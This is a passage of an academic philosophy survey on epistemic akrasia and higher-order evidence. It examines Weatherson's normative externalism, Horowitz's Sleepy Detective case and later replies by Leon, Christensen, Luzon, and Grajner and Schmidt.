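Weatherson also argues that telling people to live up to their principles leads to a regress, because they can be wrong about what their principles require. Suppose a man believes in keeping his promises but wrongly thinks that this allows him to break a promise he made under mild pressure. If he should do what his principle actually requires, then a requirement he doesn't recognise binds him, which the advice was meant to avoid. If he should do what he thinks it requires, the same problem arises again, because he can also be wrong about what he thinks.

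He makes a parallel claim about belief. He rejects what he calls level-crossing principles, which say that a belief's being proper is necessarily connected to its being proper to believe that it is. Enkratic requirements are principles of this kind. Weatherson holds instead that a rational person has to change her credence in a claim only when she gets new evidence that bears on it, a view he calls Change Evidentialism. Russell describes his example of Aki, who has been convinced by bad arguments that nobody should believe anything on the basis of testimony. When a friend tells her that the Detroit Tigers won last night, she believes it, though she would otherwise have doubted it because they were playing a stronger team. Weatherson says that Aki is perfectly rational, and that she should believe both that the Tigers won and that it is irrational for her to believe it.

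The book connects its two halves by applying the same objections to both. Someone who thinks dreams are the best guide to the future doesn't become more rational by believing what he dreams, and he can also be wrong about what his own standard tells him to believe. Weatherson adds an argument that applies only to belief. People can have evidence without being in a position to know that they have it, as in Lasonen-Aarnio's example of Mosi, and this makes akratic belief permissible in some cases. He thinks every argument against akrasia is also an argument that people can always tell what their evidence is, and that all these arguments fail.

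### Frances and the man with the axe

In an earlier paper, *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), Weatherson argues more directly from action to belief. In the paper's example, a student named Frances thinks she may lie to stop someone from doing something seriously immoral. Weatherson stipulates that she is right, and that in such a situation she should lie. At university, brilliant Kantian professors argue that lying is immoral, and she knows that their reasons are much stronger than any she can give for her own view. After a particularly brilliant lecture, a man with an axe comes to her door, says he plans to kill her flatmate, and asks where the flatmate is. The flatmate is hiding just behind her. If she says the flatmate is at the police station across the road, the man will go there and the police will arrest him. If she says anything else, or nothing, her flatmate will be in great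 danger.

Weatherson thinks she should lie, since he has stipulated that lying is right in such cases. But he also thinks she should believe that lying would be wrong, because she has excellent expert testimony for this and no good reason to reject it. So she should do something that she should believe she shouldn't do. If this is possible for actions, Weatherson thinks it is probably possible for beliefs too, and what someone should believe can differ from what she should believe she should believe.

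One could object that we choose our actions but not our beliefs, so different norms may apply to them. Weatherson doesn't think beliefs are so different from actions, but he argues that the objection would help him even if they were. People can reasonably expect coherence from what someone does after careful thought, but they judge involuntary processes by their results. Nobody criticises a digestive system for failing to cohere with the rest of the body. This comparison is weak, however, because people do criticise involuntary beliefs for being incoherent, as when someone can't help believing two contradictory things.

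A more serious objection is that the professors' testimony may affect what Frances should do. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends an enkratic requirement that covers intentions as well as beliefs, so Frances would violate it if she intended to lie while believing that this intention was irrational. Titelbaum imagines persuading her to believe what a professor says about lying. You might point out that he knows a lot about ethics, has thought hard about such cases and has often been right. If she asked why she should do as he says, you could give the same reasons. Titelbaum concludes that any reason to believe the professor is equally a reason to do as he says, and vice versa.

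If Titelbaum is right, Weatherson can't stipulate both that Frances should lie and that she should believe her professors. Perhaps their testimony is so strong that rationality forbids her to lie. Or perhaps rationality requires her to lie, in which case whatever makes this true also gives her reason to reject their testimony. Either way, it isn't rational for her to intend to lie while believing that this is irrational. Titelbaum adds that Frances might be in a dilemma in which every option is flawed. That wouldn't be a counterexample either, because his principle is violated only if rationality permits the akratic combination.

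Weatherson can answer that moral testimony doesn't give people reasons to act the way factual testimony does. If a chemist tells Frances that a drink is poisonous, she has reason not to drink it because she wants to stay alive. Her professors' testimony that lying is wrong should affect what she does only if she wants to avoid doing wrong as such, and Weatherson thinks she shouldn't have this motive. If she cares about her flatmate's life, their lectures give her no reason to care about it less. So she could have strong reason to believe her professors without having any reason to do as they say.

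Many people will find this view of moral motivation hard to accept. Someone who has been badly wrong about morality before might well want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and it isn't obvious that this is a bad motive. The answer also shows that Frances should lie only in the moral sense, while Titelbaum's principle is about rationality. Titelbaum accepts that a person's reasons for action can differ from her reasons for belief. He uses Bernard Williams's example of someone about to drink a glass of petrol that she thinks is gin. The fact that it is petrol may be a reason for her not to drink it, even though she has no reason to believe that she shouldn't. But he finds it implausible that rationality both requires her to believe that it is gin and forbids her to drink it.

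He also doubts that there are similar cases in which both attitudes are beliefs. If only facts within a person's cognitive reach can be reasons for belief, she has the same facts available when she asks whether a claim is true and when she asks whether she should believe it. Weatherson admits that Frances's case combines a norm of action with a norm of belief, whereas the cases he wants to defend involve only norms of belief. He doesn't think this difference matters much, but Titelbaum's distinction between moral and rational requirements suggests it does.

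Aki's case helps Weatherson more because both of her attitudes are beliefs. One could adapt Titelbaum's reply by saying that any reason to believe testimony is worthless is also a reason not to believe her friend. Weatherson can answer that arguments about testimony aren't evidence about whether the Tigers won. His opponents would have to say that these arguments make it irrational for Aki to rely on her friend's word, even though it is good evidence.

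Richard Feldman, whom Titelbaum cites in support of his principle, objects that nobody could have a reasonable and true belief of the form "T, but my overall evidence does not support T". If the second half is true, the believer doesn't have good enough evidence for the first half, so nobody could know such a thing. Weatherson replies that the objection matters only if justified beliefs must be knowable but needn't be known. If justified beliefs must be knowledge, his view doesn't justify the combination, because its second half is false in the cases that interest him. If they don't have to be knowable, he sees no problem, since the person has good evidence for each half.

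The position between these two may not be as odd as Weatherson suggests. If you have one ticket in a large lottery, it seems reasonable to believe that you will lose, even if you don't know it. But a belief may be unreasonable if you can tell just from its content that you couldn't know it. Believing "It is raining, but nobody believes that it is" seems unreasonable for this reason, however strong the evidence for each half.

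### Judgments Screen Evidence

Weatherson thinks that many of his opponents need an assumption he calls "Judgments Screen Evidence". One piece of evidence screens off another if the other makes no further difference once you have the first. For example, a detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that he was at the crime scene. If she already knows that he was there when the crime took place, finding his fingerprints adds nothing to the case against him. On this assumption, your judgment screens off the evidence on which you based it, so once you have judged that a claim is true, the fact that you made this judgment replaces your original evidence.

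The principle has some appeal. If a rational person judges that a claim is true, this gives other people some reason to believe it, so it would be strange if it gave her none. But if she treated her judgment as an extra reason alongside the evidence that led to it, she would be counting the same evidence twice. The principle avoids this by letting her count only the judgment, but Weatherson points out that she could also avoid it by counting only the original evidence.

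He argues that Christensen's view of higher-order evidence needs this principle. His example is a woman who makes a correct deduction and then learns that she has taken a drug that badly impairs people's ability to make deductions. Christensen thinks this is evidence against her conclusion. But, as with Aisha's fuel, her evidence still entails the conclusion, so Weatherson thinks she should stay certain of it unless her only evidence is now her own unreliable judgment. He doesn't claim that Christensen argues from the principle.

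Disagreement raises the same issue. Suppose two equally reliable people examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. If only their judgments now count as evidence, each has as much reason to accept the other's conclusion as her own. If the original evidence still counts, it supports the conclusion of whoever judged it correctly, even if their judgments cancel out.

Weatherson's first argument against the principle uses medical cases. Christensen thinks that if a sleep-deprived doctor like Anya has a duty to check a prescription, this shows that she should be less confident in it. Weatherson disagrees, because before prescribing a drug, a doctor may have to be sure that she knows which drug is right, not merely know which is right.

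He compares this doctor with Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours. Doctors at this stage of a shift are usually too cautious, and Helen knows this, though she is in fact an exception. She thinks that 100 micrograms of a drug is probably the right treatment for a patient in some discomfort, but it would harm him on some realistic explanations of his symptoms. More tests would rule these out, and she would have ordered them if she had just come on duty. If her evidence now consists only of her judgment and what she knows about tired doctors, it seems she should be more confident and skip the tests. Weatherson thinks this would be terrible medical practice and concludes that the principle is false.

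However, he has already argued that what a doctor should do is a poor guide to what she should believe. Helen's duty of care may be so strict that she has to order the tests even if she should be more confident in her diagnosis. If the duty to check doesn't show that the tired doctor should lose confidence, Helen's duty to order tests doesn't show that she shouldn't become more confident.

Weatherson's main argument is that the principle leads to a regress. Under the principle, when a man judges some evidence, the fact that he made this judgment replaces the evidence. If he then makes a new judgment from that fact, the new judgment replaces the old one by the same reasoning. A third judgment replaces the second, and so on, until he has no evidence left. Weatherson considers two ways to stop the regress.

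A defender could say that the regress is harmless because a rational person makes only judgments that she would still make after taking into account that she had made them. Weatherson replies with the example of a man who is slightly overconfident about baseball. For someone who knows only that the man's credence in a result is *x*, the rational credence is *x* + sin(2π*x*)/50. If his credence that the home team will win is 0.75, the formula gives 0.73. Applying it to 0.73 gives about 0.71, and further corrections move him towards 0.5. The formula leaves only the credences 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, so these would be the only ones he could rationally have. But if he knows that the home team is much stronger, and that stronger teams usually win but far from always, his credence should be high but below 1.

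The other way out of the regress is to let the first judgment replace the evidence but not let later judgments replace the first. Weatherson sees no good reason to stop there. Suppose a woman knows that a basket contains only two apples and two oranges. She has made mistakes with simple sums before, but she also greatly overestimates how likely she is to have made one. If she corrects only for her mistakes, she shouldn't be very confident that there are four pieces of fruit. If she also corrects for her excessive self-doubt, she should be fairly confident. Weatherson thinks she should simply believe there are four, because her evidence obviously entails it. In his book he concludes that the correct principle is the reverse of Judgments Screen Evidence. The reasons on which you base a judgment screen off the judgment, so the regress never starts.

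The baseball case suggests a better reason to stop after the first judgment than Weatherson allows. The man's formula describes the errors in his original credences, perhaps because someone compared them with the results of past games, but not the errors in his corrected credences. He can correct 0.75 to 0.73 and then stop, because he has no evidence that 0.73 is overconfident. If he later finds that his corrections are also biased, he can correct for that too. He needs only as many corrections as he has evidence for, which won't usually lead to a regress.

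Russell also denies that Weatherson's opponents need the principle. He discusses Weatherson's example of Milica, whose reliable friend Danail tells her that he saw a friend of theirs at the shopping centre. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at evaluating testimony. Weatherson says that she should remain confident, because the drug gives her no reason to think that Danail is unreliable or that their friend wasn't there. Russell replies that the drug gives her reason to distrust the conclusion she drew from Danail's testimony, just as learning that he was lying would. She can have this reason without losing her evidence, because she has reason to doubt how she used it.

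This reply makes the failure of Judgments Screen Evidence much less damaging to Weatherson's opponents. They still have to explain how doubt about one's reasoning can make a belief irrational when the evidence entails it, and they face Lasonen-Aarnio's arguments against unlimited defeat. But they can answer Weatherson's regress and still judge, as most people probably do, that Milica should become less confident. Weatherson accepts that a single counterexample would refute Change Evidentialism, so he has to explain this judgment away.

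### Standards that it is rational to accept

Russell's most general objection is that Weatherson gives no weight to standards that it is rational for a person to accept. Russell is willing to grant that being guided by standards you merely happen to hold is not good in itself, but he finds this harder to believe about standards that are rational for you to accept.

Weatherson's dilemma about Antoine doesn't answer this objection. He says that following the principles your evidence really supports is already a form of externalism. But in his own example, Frances's evidence really does support her professors' false view that she mustn't lie. If she followed that view, she would tell the man with the axe the truth. According to normative externalism, she should lie, so it can't be the view that you should follow the principles your evidence supports.

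Weatherson could reply that the principle is worth believing on Frances's evidence but not worth following, since following it would probably get her flatmate killed. This explains why she should lie, but Russell needs only the weaker claim that being guided by a reasonable principle counts for something. Suppose Frances is horrified but tells the truth because she has good reason to think she must, while another student tells it because she doesn't care what happens to her flatmate. Both do the wrong thing, but Frances seems better in at least one respect. Russell would say she may be blameless if she did the best she could with the evidence she had and should have had. He doesn't think this excuses Antoine or Robespierre, because they were careless about what was morally obvious.

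Russell also complains that normative externalism gives people no guidance, since someone who doesn't know whether an action is right learns nothing from being told to do it if it is right. This complaint is less persuasive than his point about blame. A theory of what makes actions right doesn't also have to be a method for identifying them, and the advice to follow the principles it is rational to accept doesn't help someone who can't tell which principles those are.

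Even if Russell is right that reasonable standards count for something, akratic beliefs could still be rational. Aki's belief about the Tigers could be rational because her friend's testimony supports it, even if Aki is open to criticism for ignoring arguments she finds convincing. This would refute only Weatherson's stronger claim that nothing is wrong with the belief or the believer.

Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't make this stronger claim. Whiting notes in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* that people who reject enkratic requirements typically still think something is wrong with the akratic combination, and he cites her as an example. She criticises the dispositions of akratic people, whereas Weatherson thinks a person's own view of her standards has no importance in itself, so he sees nothing left to criticise once her beliefs fit her evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio's case against unlimited defeat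 also allows that doubts about one's own reasoning may sometimes make a belief irrational, whereas Weatherson's Change Evidentialism implies that they do so only if they bear on whether the belief is true.

Weatherson's 2009 paper is closer to her position on this point. He accepts that you shouldn't believe what a kitchen scale shows if you have no reason to think it is reliable. But he argues that people must be able to make some basic inferences without first justifying them, since otherwise every justification would need another. Inferring a claim from the denial of its denial may be one of these. If a talented but mistaken logician casts doubt on this rule, a student may no longer be justified in believing that the inference is good, yet she may still be justified in making it. On this earlier view, doubt about the quality of one's evidence is often, but not always, a reason to be less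 confident.

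## Horowitz's case against akratic belief

Weatherson sees nothing to criticise in an akratic person whose beliefs fit her evidence. Horowitz (2014), in *Evidence as a guide to truth*, tests this view by working out what such a person would infer, bet on and do. She starts from the idea that anyone who wants to know what the world is like does best to believe what her evidence supports. If so, a person's beliefs about the world should line up with her beliefs about what her evidence supports. Horowitz argues that someone whose beliefs don't line up can reason and act in plainly irrational ways, and that this counts heavily against level-splitting.

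Her main example is the Sleepy Detective. Sam is trying to identify a jewel thief, and he knows that his evidence will strongly support the guilt of one of his many suspects. Late one night, after hours of work, he concludes that Lucy is the thief. He has read the evidence correctly. But when he calls his partner, Alex, she tells him that he has been up all night and that his late-night reasoning was sloppy nine times out of the last ten. She says he is always very confident at these times but almost always wrong about what the evidence supports, so it probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt. Sam hadn't thought about his record before, but he has good reason to trust Alex, and he believes her.

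Sam's position resembles Aisha's in the cockpit, but his record is much worse. Pilots at Aisha's altitude get their calculations right half the time, so she has reason to be unsure what her instruments support, whereas Sam has reason to think that his evidence does not support Lucy's guilt. His case also differs from Watson's, because Holmes's criticism of Watson's reasoning left open whether the evidence at the scene pointed to the butler. Alex's warning is about which suspect the evidence supports, so it is much harder for Sam to say that it has no bearing on who stole the jewels.

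Horowitz compares three responses. On the steadfast view, Sam should remain confident that Lucy is the thief and that his evidence supports this, because he read the evidence correctly and Alex's warning happens to be misleading. On conciliatory views, he should lose confidence in both claims, because he has no independent reason to think that this night is an exception. Andersen lists Thomas Kelly and Titelbaum as defenders of the steadfast view, and Christensen and Feldman as defenders of conciliatory ones. Both camps think Sam's confidence in Lucy's guilt should fit his opinion of the evidence. Level-splitters allow the two to conflict, and think Sam should stay confident that Lucy is the thief while believing that his evidence doesn't support this.

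Level-splitting can look attractive in other cases. Andersen describes Beth, who works through a long proof and competently deduces its conclusion. She knows that people often slip up in proofs of this length, so given what she knows about people like her, it may be very likely that she has made a mistake. A level-splitter says that she can be confident of the conclusion and also confident that her evidence doesn't support it. Horowitz objects to this kind of response. If these objections succeed, they don't settle whether Sam should be steadfast or conciliatory.

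### The misleading file

If Sam splits levels, he can reason as follows:

1. Lucy is the thief.
2. My file does not support Lucy's guilt.
3. My file strongly supports the guilt of one of the suspects.
4. So my file strongly supports the guilt of someone who didn't do it.

He believes the first premise because of the codes and letters, the second because of Alex, and the third because he knew it when he took the case. It follows that his evidence is misleading. He also has to explain how he found the thief. He had only the file to go on, and he thinks it points to someone else, so he must have misread it and hit on the right name by luck. Luzon mentions a further step in Horowitz's argument. Someone in this position should be glad that she didn't follow the evidence, so Sam should be glad that he was tired, since he would otherwise have believed something false.

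Suppose Sam's credence that Lucy is the thief is 0.95, but his credence that the file supports her guilt is only 0.1, so he is 0.9 confident that it supports another suspect's guilt. He must then have a credence of at least 0.95 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85 that Lucy did it *and* the file points to someone else. If he learned that the file does point to someone else, he should be at least 0.85 ÷ 0.9, or about 94%, confident that it is misleading. Yet he initially thought it was good evidence. If he thought that files as strong as this one identify the thief 95% of the time, his credence in Lucy's guilt should be at most 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

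Horowitz objects that Sam has no reason to think the file is misleading. He would have one if he learned that someone had forged the letters, but Alex has told him only about Sam's own reasoning. Horowitz makes the same point with a variant in which Alex tells Sam, falsely, that someone has put a reason-distorting drug in his coffee. It would be absurd for Sam to infer from this that the photographs and letters point to an innocent person. Horowitz makes an exception for unusual situations, one of them involving a dartboard, in which a person expects from the start that her evidence will point away from the truth, but Sam has no such expectation.

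Leon replies on behalf of level-splitters in *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*. She agrees that it would be silly for Sam to decide that his file points away from the truth because of what Alex says about his coffee, but she denies that level-splitters must conclude this. A reason to doubt your own abilities needn't turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it. Sam could become less confident that Lucy is guilty, or he could form no opinion about whether the file points towards the truth. Leon says that if she had interpreted her evidence after drinking Irish coffee, she might wait until morning to decide what it showed. Similarly, she thinks someone who completes a long proof can be confident of its conclusion and regard their evidence as an imperfect guide without thinking that it supports the opposite.

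These suggestions don't successfully defend the level-splitting response to Sam's case. If Sam becomes less confident that Lucy is guilty, he moves towards the conciliatory response. If he forms no opinion about the file, he disregards what Alex has told him, since someone who is wrong nine times out of ten has good reason to think he is wrong this time.

Leon's reply is stronger in cases that differ from Sam's. "My evidence doesn't support this" can mean that the evidence is inconclusive, and inconclusive evidence needn't mislead anyone. Suppose Sam didn't know that his file strongly supported one suspect's guilt, and thought it 90% likely that the file left the matter open. He could then believe that Lucy was the thief without believing that the file supported someone else's guilt. He would still have to think he had been lucky, because he would be confident of something he thought his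 evidence left open. So Leon's reply limits Horowitz's argument about misleading evidence to cases in which the evidence must support some answer, but doesn't remove the problem about luck.

### Ten late nights

Sam could also use his belief about Lucy to dismiss Alex's warning. He believes that Lucy is the thief, and he remembers concluding last night that she was. He could infer that he got it right last night, which is some reason to think that he wasn't being sloppy. This is obviously a bad way to answer Alex, because her warning is a reason to doubt that Lucy is the thief, and he has replied by assuming that she is.

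The problem grows if he does it repeatedly. Suppose Sam works late on ten separate thefts. Each time he reads the file correctly, names a suspect with a credence of 0.95, hears the same warning from Alex, and splits levels. Nobody ever tells him who the thieves really were. He can then argue:

1. I named a suspect on each of ten late nights.
2. I should expect 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 of those names to be right.
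3. Someone who names the right suspect about 95% of the time is good at identifying thieves.
4. So I am good at identifying thieves late at night.

He also thinks that the files supported his choice in only about one of the ten cases (10 × 0.1). So he should expect at least 8.5 of the names to be right even though the file pointed to someone else. He might conclude that his files are systematically misleading and that his tiredness kept him from being misled. Or, since he thinks that good files usually identify the thief, he might conclude that he read them well all along and that Alex is wrong about him. Horowitz argues that level-splitting is therefore unstable in the long run, because beliefs about who committed the crimes overturn the beliefs about reliability that were supposed to coexist with them.

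A genuine record of this kind would be an excellent reply to Alex, since nine right answers out of ten are about 43 million times as likely from someone who is right 90% of the time as from someone who is right 10% of the time. But Sam has no such record, because he counted his own opinions as successes without checking them.

A level-splitter could answer that this kind of reasoning is bad whoever does it. A driver can't show that her fuel gauge is accurate by comparing each day's reading with a belief about the tank that she based on that reading. It may still be reasonable for her to believe the gauge each day. So the fact that a belief can't be used to test the reasoning behind it doesn't show that the belief is irrational, and a level-splitter can say that Sam shouldn't use his beliefs about the thieves to test his own reasoning.

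This answer addresses Sam's inference that he is good at identifying thieves, but not the expectation behind it. Even if he never draws any conclusion about his abilities, by simple arithmetic he must expect about 9.5 correct names from a method he believes nearly always misreads the files. The driver's expectations don't conflict in this way, because she has no reason to think her gauge is broken. If someone reliable told her that it had been wrong on nine of the last ten days, she would be foolish to keep trusting it.

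### The raid and the bets

Someone who is 95% confident that Lucy stole the jewels would normally be willing to tell his colleagues to search her flat and arrest her. If Sam is akratic and they ask him why, he can't appeal to the file, because he thinks it probably points to someone else. He would be recommending that the police jail Lucy while admitting that the evidence doesn't support it.

Weatherson's point about doctors gives level-splitters a partial answer. Like a doctor, a detective may have a duty to be sure before he acts, and so not to arrest anyone until he can justify the arrest to a court. Sam could then be right to believe that Lucy is guilty but wrong to recommend the raid.

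Bets avoid this complication because Sam can make them without affecting anyone else's liberty. With a credence of 0.95 in Lucy's guilt, he should be willing to risk $9 to win $1 if she is guilty, for an expected gain of 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $9 = $0.50. With a credence of 0.9 that the file doesn't support her guilt, he should also be willing to risk $5 to win $1 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $5 = $0.40. He wins both bets only if Lucy is guilty and the file doesn't support her guilt, which he thinks is at least 85% likely. Someone who believed that such files identify the thief 95% of the time would expect to win both less than once in twenty tries. Horowitz thinks it is irrational to treat a bet on a claim and a bet on whether one's evidence supports that claim as unrelated.

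Coates could say that refusing the bet on Lucy is a good policy, as he does about Watson, but then the rationality of Sam's confidence would matter as little as that of Watson's.

### Irrational, or only strange?

None of these results is a contradiction. Sam's credences obey the laws of probability, so a bookmaker can't offer him a set of bets that is certain to lose him money. That would be possible if Sam were 0.95 confident that Lucy was guilty and 0.95 confident that she was innocent. A file can also mislead a detective, and a tired detective can stumble on the right name. A level-splitter can therefore accept everything Horowitz derives and say that Sam's evidence supports some surprising conclusions. If the evidence supports each premise, it isn't obvious why Sam should refuse to believe what follows from them.

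One might also accept Worsnip's distinction between what a person's reasons support and what coherence requires. The strange bets and inferences would then show that Sam is incoherent, but not that he has responded badly to his reasons. If level-splitting is a claim only about reasons, Horowitz's examples would not count against it.

The argument about the misleading file isn't easy to set aside, because it is about reasons. Horowitz objects that Sam has been given no reason to believe the file is misleading, not merely that the claim sounds odd. Neither the file nor Alex's warning supports the claim, and the two together are an odd source of support, since the warning is about how Sam read the file. A level-splitter who thinks that Sam should follow his reasons has to say that they support the claim anyway. The level-splitter could deny that a person's reasons for two claims always give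 her reason to believe both together. But Sam's credences make the combined claim at least 85% likely, so this would mean giving up the idea that his credences should obey the laws of probability. The track record adds less to the case against level-splitting, because other theories of belief have similar trouble with self-made records. The raid and the bets mostly repeat in action what is already strange about Sam's credences.

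Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, agrees with Horowitz that Sam would be irrational to remain confident, but he doesn't explain this by akrasia. He argues that learning that he reasons badly when tired gives Sam a reason to be less confident that Lucy is the thief, whatever Sam thinks about rationality. Christensen imagines a man called Stu who does a calculation, learns that he is short of oxygen, and stays just as confident of his answer. Stu would be irrational even if he had no concept of a rational belief and so never thought of his own as irrational. Christensen also imagines that Sam accepts an absurd theory on which a belief is rational as long as it expresses the believer's own unbending judgment. Sam could then regard his belief in Lucy's guilt as rational, so he wouldn't be akratic, but he would still be wrong to stay confident.

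If Christensen is right, the Sleepy Detective can't show that akrasia as such is irrational, since Sam's mistake remains even without the akrasia. Christensen's diagnosis fits his defence elsewhere of some akratic beliefs, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks Sam should split levels, because it implies that Sam should lose confidence in Lucy's guilt.

To test the two explanations against each other, we need an akratic person who has no reason to distrust her reasoning about the question. Weatherson's Aki, who trusts her friend about the Tigers despite the arguments against testimony, comes close. Nobody has told her that she tends to be wrong about baseball results. She must still regard herself as lucky to be right about the Tigers, as Horowitz's argument predicts, but it is far less clear that she should become less confident that they won. Christensen's explanation fits this difference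 between Aki and Sam, while a general ban on akrasia treats them alike. Hawthorne and colleagues go further than Christensen's diagnosis of Sam requires, and conclude that the case for principles forbidding akrasia is "surprisingly weak".

### A claim that can't be both true and supported

Opponents of akrasia who want a general ban therefore need to find a fault that Sam and Aki share. Feldman pointed to one candidate. Someone who believes x, and also believes that it is irrational for her to believe x, need only combine the two beliefs to reach "x, but it is irrational for me to believe x". This sounds much like "it is raining, but I don't believe it", which philosophers call Moore-paradoxical after G. E. Moore. Horowitz also notes the resemblance.

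The resemblance doesn't prove much by itself. As Grajner and Schmidt say, the two halves of the akratic sentence can both be true, and someone who believes "p and not-p" seems to be in a clearly worse state than someone with an akratic belief. The comparison with Moore's sentence is imperfect too. If you believe that it is raining and that you don't believe it, your belief makes itself false. If you believe that it is raining and that this belief is irrational, you may be right on both counts.

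Luzon thinks that the comparison can be repaired. To explain why Horowitz's arguments aren't enough, Luzon compares them with arguments about credences that violate the laws of probability. One can show that such credences lead people to accept bets that are certain to lose, but many philosophers think that this is only a symptom, and look for something wrong with the credences themselves. Similarly, a person with two contradictory beliefs has gone wrong even if she never says or does anything because of them. To find the equivalent fault in akrasia, Luzon considers the two beliefs joined into one, such as "Lucy is the thief, but my evidence doesn't support that". He argues as follows:

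1. If the joint claim is true, Sam's evidence doesn't support Lucy's guilt, so it doesn't support the joint claim either.
2. If Sam's evidence supports the joint claim, it supports each half. It then supports Lucy's guilt, which makes the second half, and so the joint claim, false.
3. So the joint claim can't be true while Sam's evidence supports it, and anyone can easily come to know this.
4. Nobody ought to believe a claim if she can easily know that her evidence supports it only if it is false.
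5. So Sam ought not to believe the joint claim.
6. If he ought not to believe the joint claim, he ought not to believe both of its halves.

Luzon calls claims of this kind treacherous. Another example is "nobody is ever permitted to believe anything", which would be false if you were permitted to believe it. He applies the argument to rationality, justification and permission as well as evidential support, so it is meant to cover several versions of the ban on akrasia.

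The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Luzon's defense of it starts from a principle that almost everyone accepts, that your evidence doesn't support a claim you know to be false. Even reliabilists have to allow that a belief loses its justification once the believer learns that it is false. Luzon thinks we accept this principle because we want evidence to be a guide to truth, and that the same reasoning applies to treacherous claims, which you know your evidence could support only if they were false. If your evidence could support such a claim, he argues, it would be as bad a guide as a murder witness who talks to the investigator despite knowing that anything he says will be false.

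The lottery paradox casts doubt on the sixth premise, since it may be reasonable to believe several claims separately but not together. Luzon answers that the probability that every ticket will lose is tiny, whereas the probability of an akratic claim can be high. If the evidence makes each half 0.99 probable, it makes the whole at least 0.98 probable. He also discusses an oracle with a perfect record who tells a woman that she won't come to believe any new conjunctions just now. She may believe separately that the oracle predicted this and that the prediction is true, but if she came to believe the two together, the prediction would be false. Luzon replies that this happens only because the prediction is about conjunctions, a feature that has nothing to do with akrasia.

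A level-splitter will probably reject the fourth premise. Sam can know that if his evidence supports the joint claim, then the claim is false. But he doesn't think that his evidence supports it, so he has no reason to infer that it is false. If support is just high probability on one's evidence, the evidence can make the joint claim 0.98 probable, and Williamson has built models of such cases. Luzon replies that the models rest on assumptions we have no reason to accept once we see evidence as a guide to truth. He admits that rejecting his premise would be less unreasonable than rejecting the principle about claims that you know to be false. The disagreement comes down to whether support is simply a matter of probability. Luzon gives people who think it is a reason to be uncomfortable, but he doesn't prove them wrong.

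His argument also does little against akrasia about exact credences. Suppose Sam's credence in Lucy's guilt is 0.95, his evidence supports only 0.93, and it makes him 0.99 sure that it doesn't support 0.95. The claim "Lucy is the thief, but my evidence doesn't support a credence of 0.95" is then at least 0.92 probable on his evidence, and it may also be true. So it isn't treacherous, although Sam has a credence that he thinks his evidence doesn't support.

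### Believing on the basis of evidence that one rejects

Grajner and Schmidt look for the fault elsewhere. They ask what it takes to believe something *because of* one's evidence, rather than merely to believe it and have good evidence for it. Epistemologists call a belief well founded when the person has good evidence for it and holds it because of that evidence.

An example from John Turri shows why this needs more than having the evidence. Two people believe that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both infer that the Spurs will win. One of them does so by ordinary logic. The other has a habit of inferring any random claim from any two things he believes, and this time he happens to land on the right one. Both have good evidence and both cite it, but only the first has a well-founded belief. Grajner and Schmidt say that the second person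 fails to appreciate how his evidence supports his conclusion. They then argue:

1. A person whose belief is well founded appreciates how her evidence supports it.
2. Someone who appreciates this believes, at least dispositionally, that her evidence supports the belief.
3. An akratic person believes that her evidence doesn't support the belief.
4. So an akratic person whose belief is well founded has contradictory beliefs about what her evidence supports.

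A dispositional belief is one that a person has without currently thinking about it. Most people who know that the square root of 256 is 16 aren't thinking about it now, but would say so if asked. Grajner and Schmidt distinguish this from being disposed to *form* a belief, like a child who could work out the answer but hasn't yet. They apply the argument to Bianca, a climber who has checked her ropes several times before abseiling down a Himalayan pitch. Her companion tells her that she is showing signs of confusion from lack of oxygen, and may have made a mistake without noticing. If Bianca accepts that her checks may not support her belief that the ropes are safe, but still holds that belief because of those checks, she relies on the checks as good evidence while doubting that they are good evidence.

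If the argument works, an akratic person contradicts herself, and nearly everyone agrees that this is irrational. But the test for a dispositional belief casts doubt on the second premise. If someone asks Sam whether his file supports Lucy's guilt, he will say that it probably doesn't. By that test he no longer believes that it does, so he has no contradictory beliefs. Grajner and Schmidt could answer that Sam then no longer appreciates how the file supports Lucy's guilt, and that his belief that she is guilty is no longer well founded. That would still be a fault in his belief, but it would not be a contradiction.

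*Misleading higher-order evidence and rationality* reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that the akratic person contradicts herself. It takes an evidentialist view and accepts that a person's evidence can support an akratic claim. But nobody can infer such a claim from her evidence in a way that makes the resulting belief rational, so nobody can rationally hold it. On this view, level-splitters are right about what the evidence supports, but their opponents are right about what people can rationally believe. The drawback is that evidence sometimes supports claims that the person who has it can't rationally believe. The paper argues that evidentialists must accept this anyway, because it also happens in cases that don't involve misleading higher-order evidence.

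Whether a level-splitter has to accept either argument depends on whether responding to evidence requires an opinion about it. A good chess player may see that a move is strong, and play it for the features of the position that make it strong, while agreeing with a coach who says her reasons are bad. Coates's Watson is similar, since the clues keep him convinced even after he accepts Holmes's verdict. If appreciating evidence is a skill shown by reasoning well, Watson has it and his belief is well founded, but if it requires an opinion about the evidence, he lacks it. Turri's example fits both accounts, since the man who infers random claims lacks both the skill and the opinion.

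### Suspending judgment about whether your belief is rational

One could try to avoid these problems by keeping the belief and suspending judgment about whether it is rational. Leon suggests a version of this when he proposes that Sam form no opinion about what his file supports. Sam would then believe "Lucy is the thief, but I have no idea whether my evidence supports that". He doesn't accuse himself of irrationality, and Luzon's argument doesn't apply to him, because Lucy could be guilty and his evidence could support both halves of what he believes.

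But suspending judgment doesn't help much with Horowitz's arguments. Suppose Sam gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the file supports Lucy's guilt and 0.5 to the claim that it supports someone else's. To keep his credence of 0.95 in her guilt, he must be at least 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 confident that she did it and the file supports someone else's guilt. So, if the file does support someone else's guilt, he must be at least 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 90% confident that it is misleading. This is hardly better than the 94% he was committed to before. Over ten late nights, he would expect to name the thief correctly 9.5 times, even though the files would support his choice only about five times. And if his colleagues asked why they should arrest Lucy rather than another suspect, he would have to say he didn't know whether he had any reason to prefer her. The file was his only way of identifying the thief,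 so if he regards it as an open question whether the file supports Lucy's guilt, he should also regard it as open whether she is guilty.

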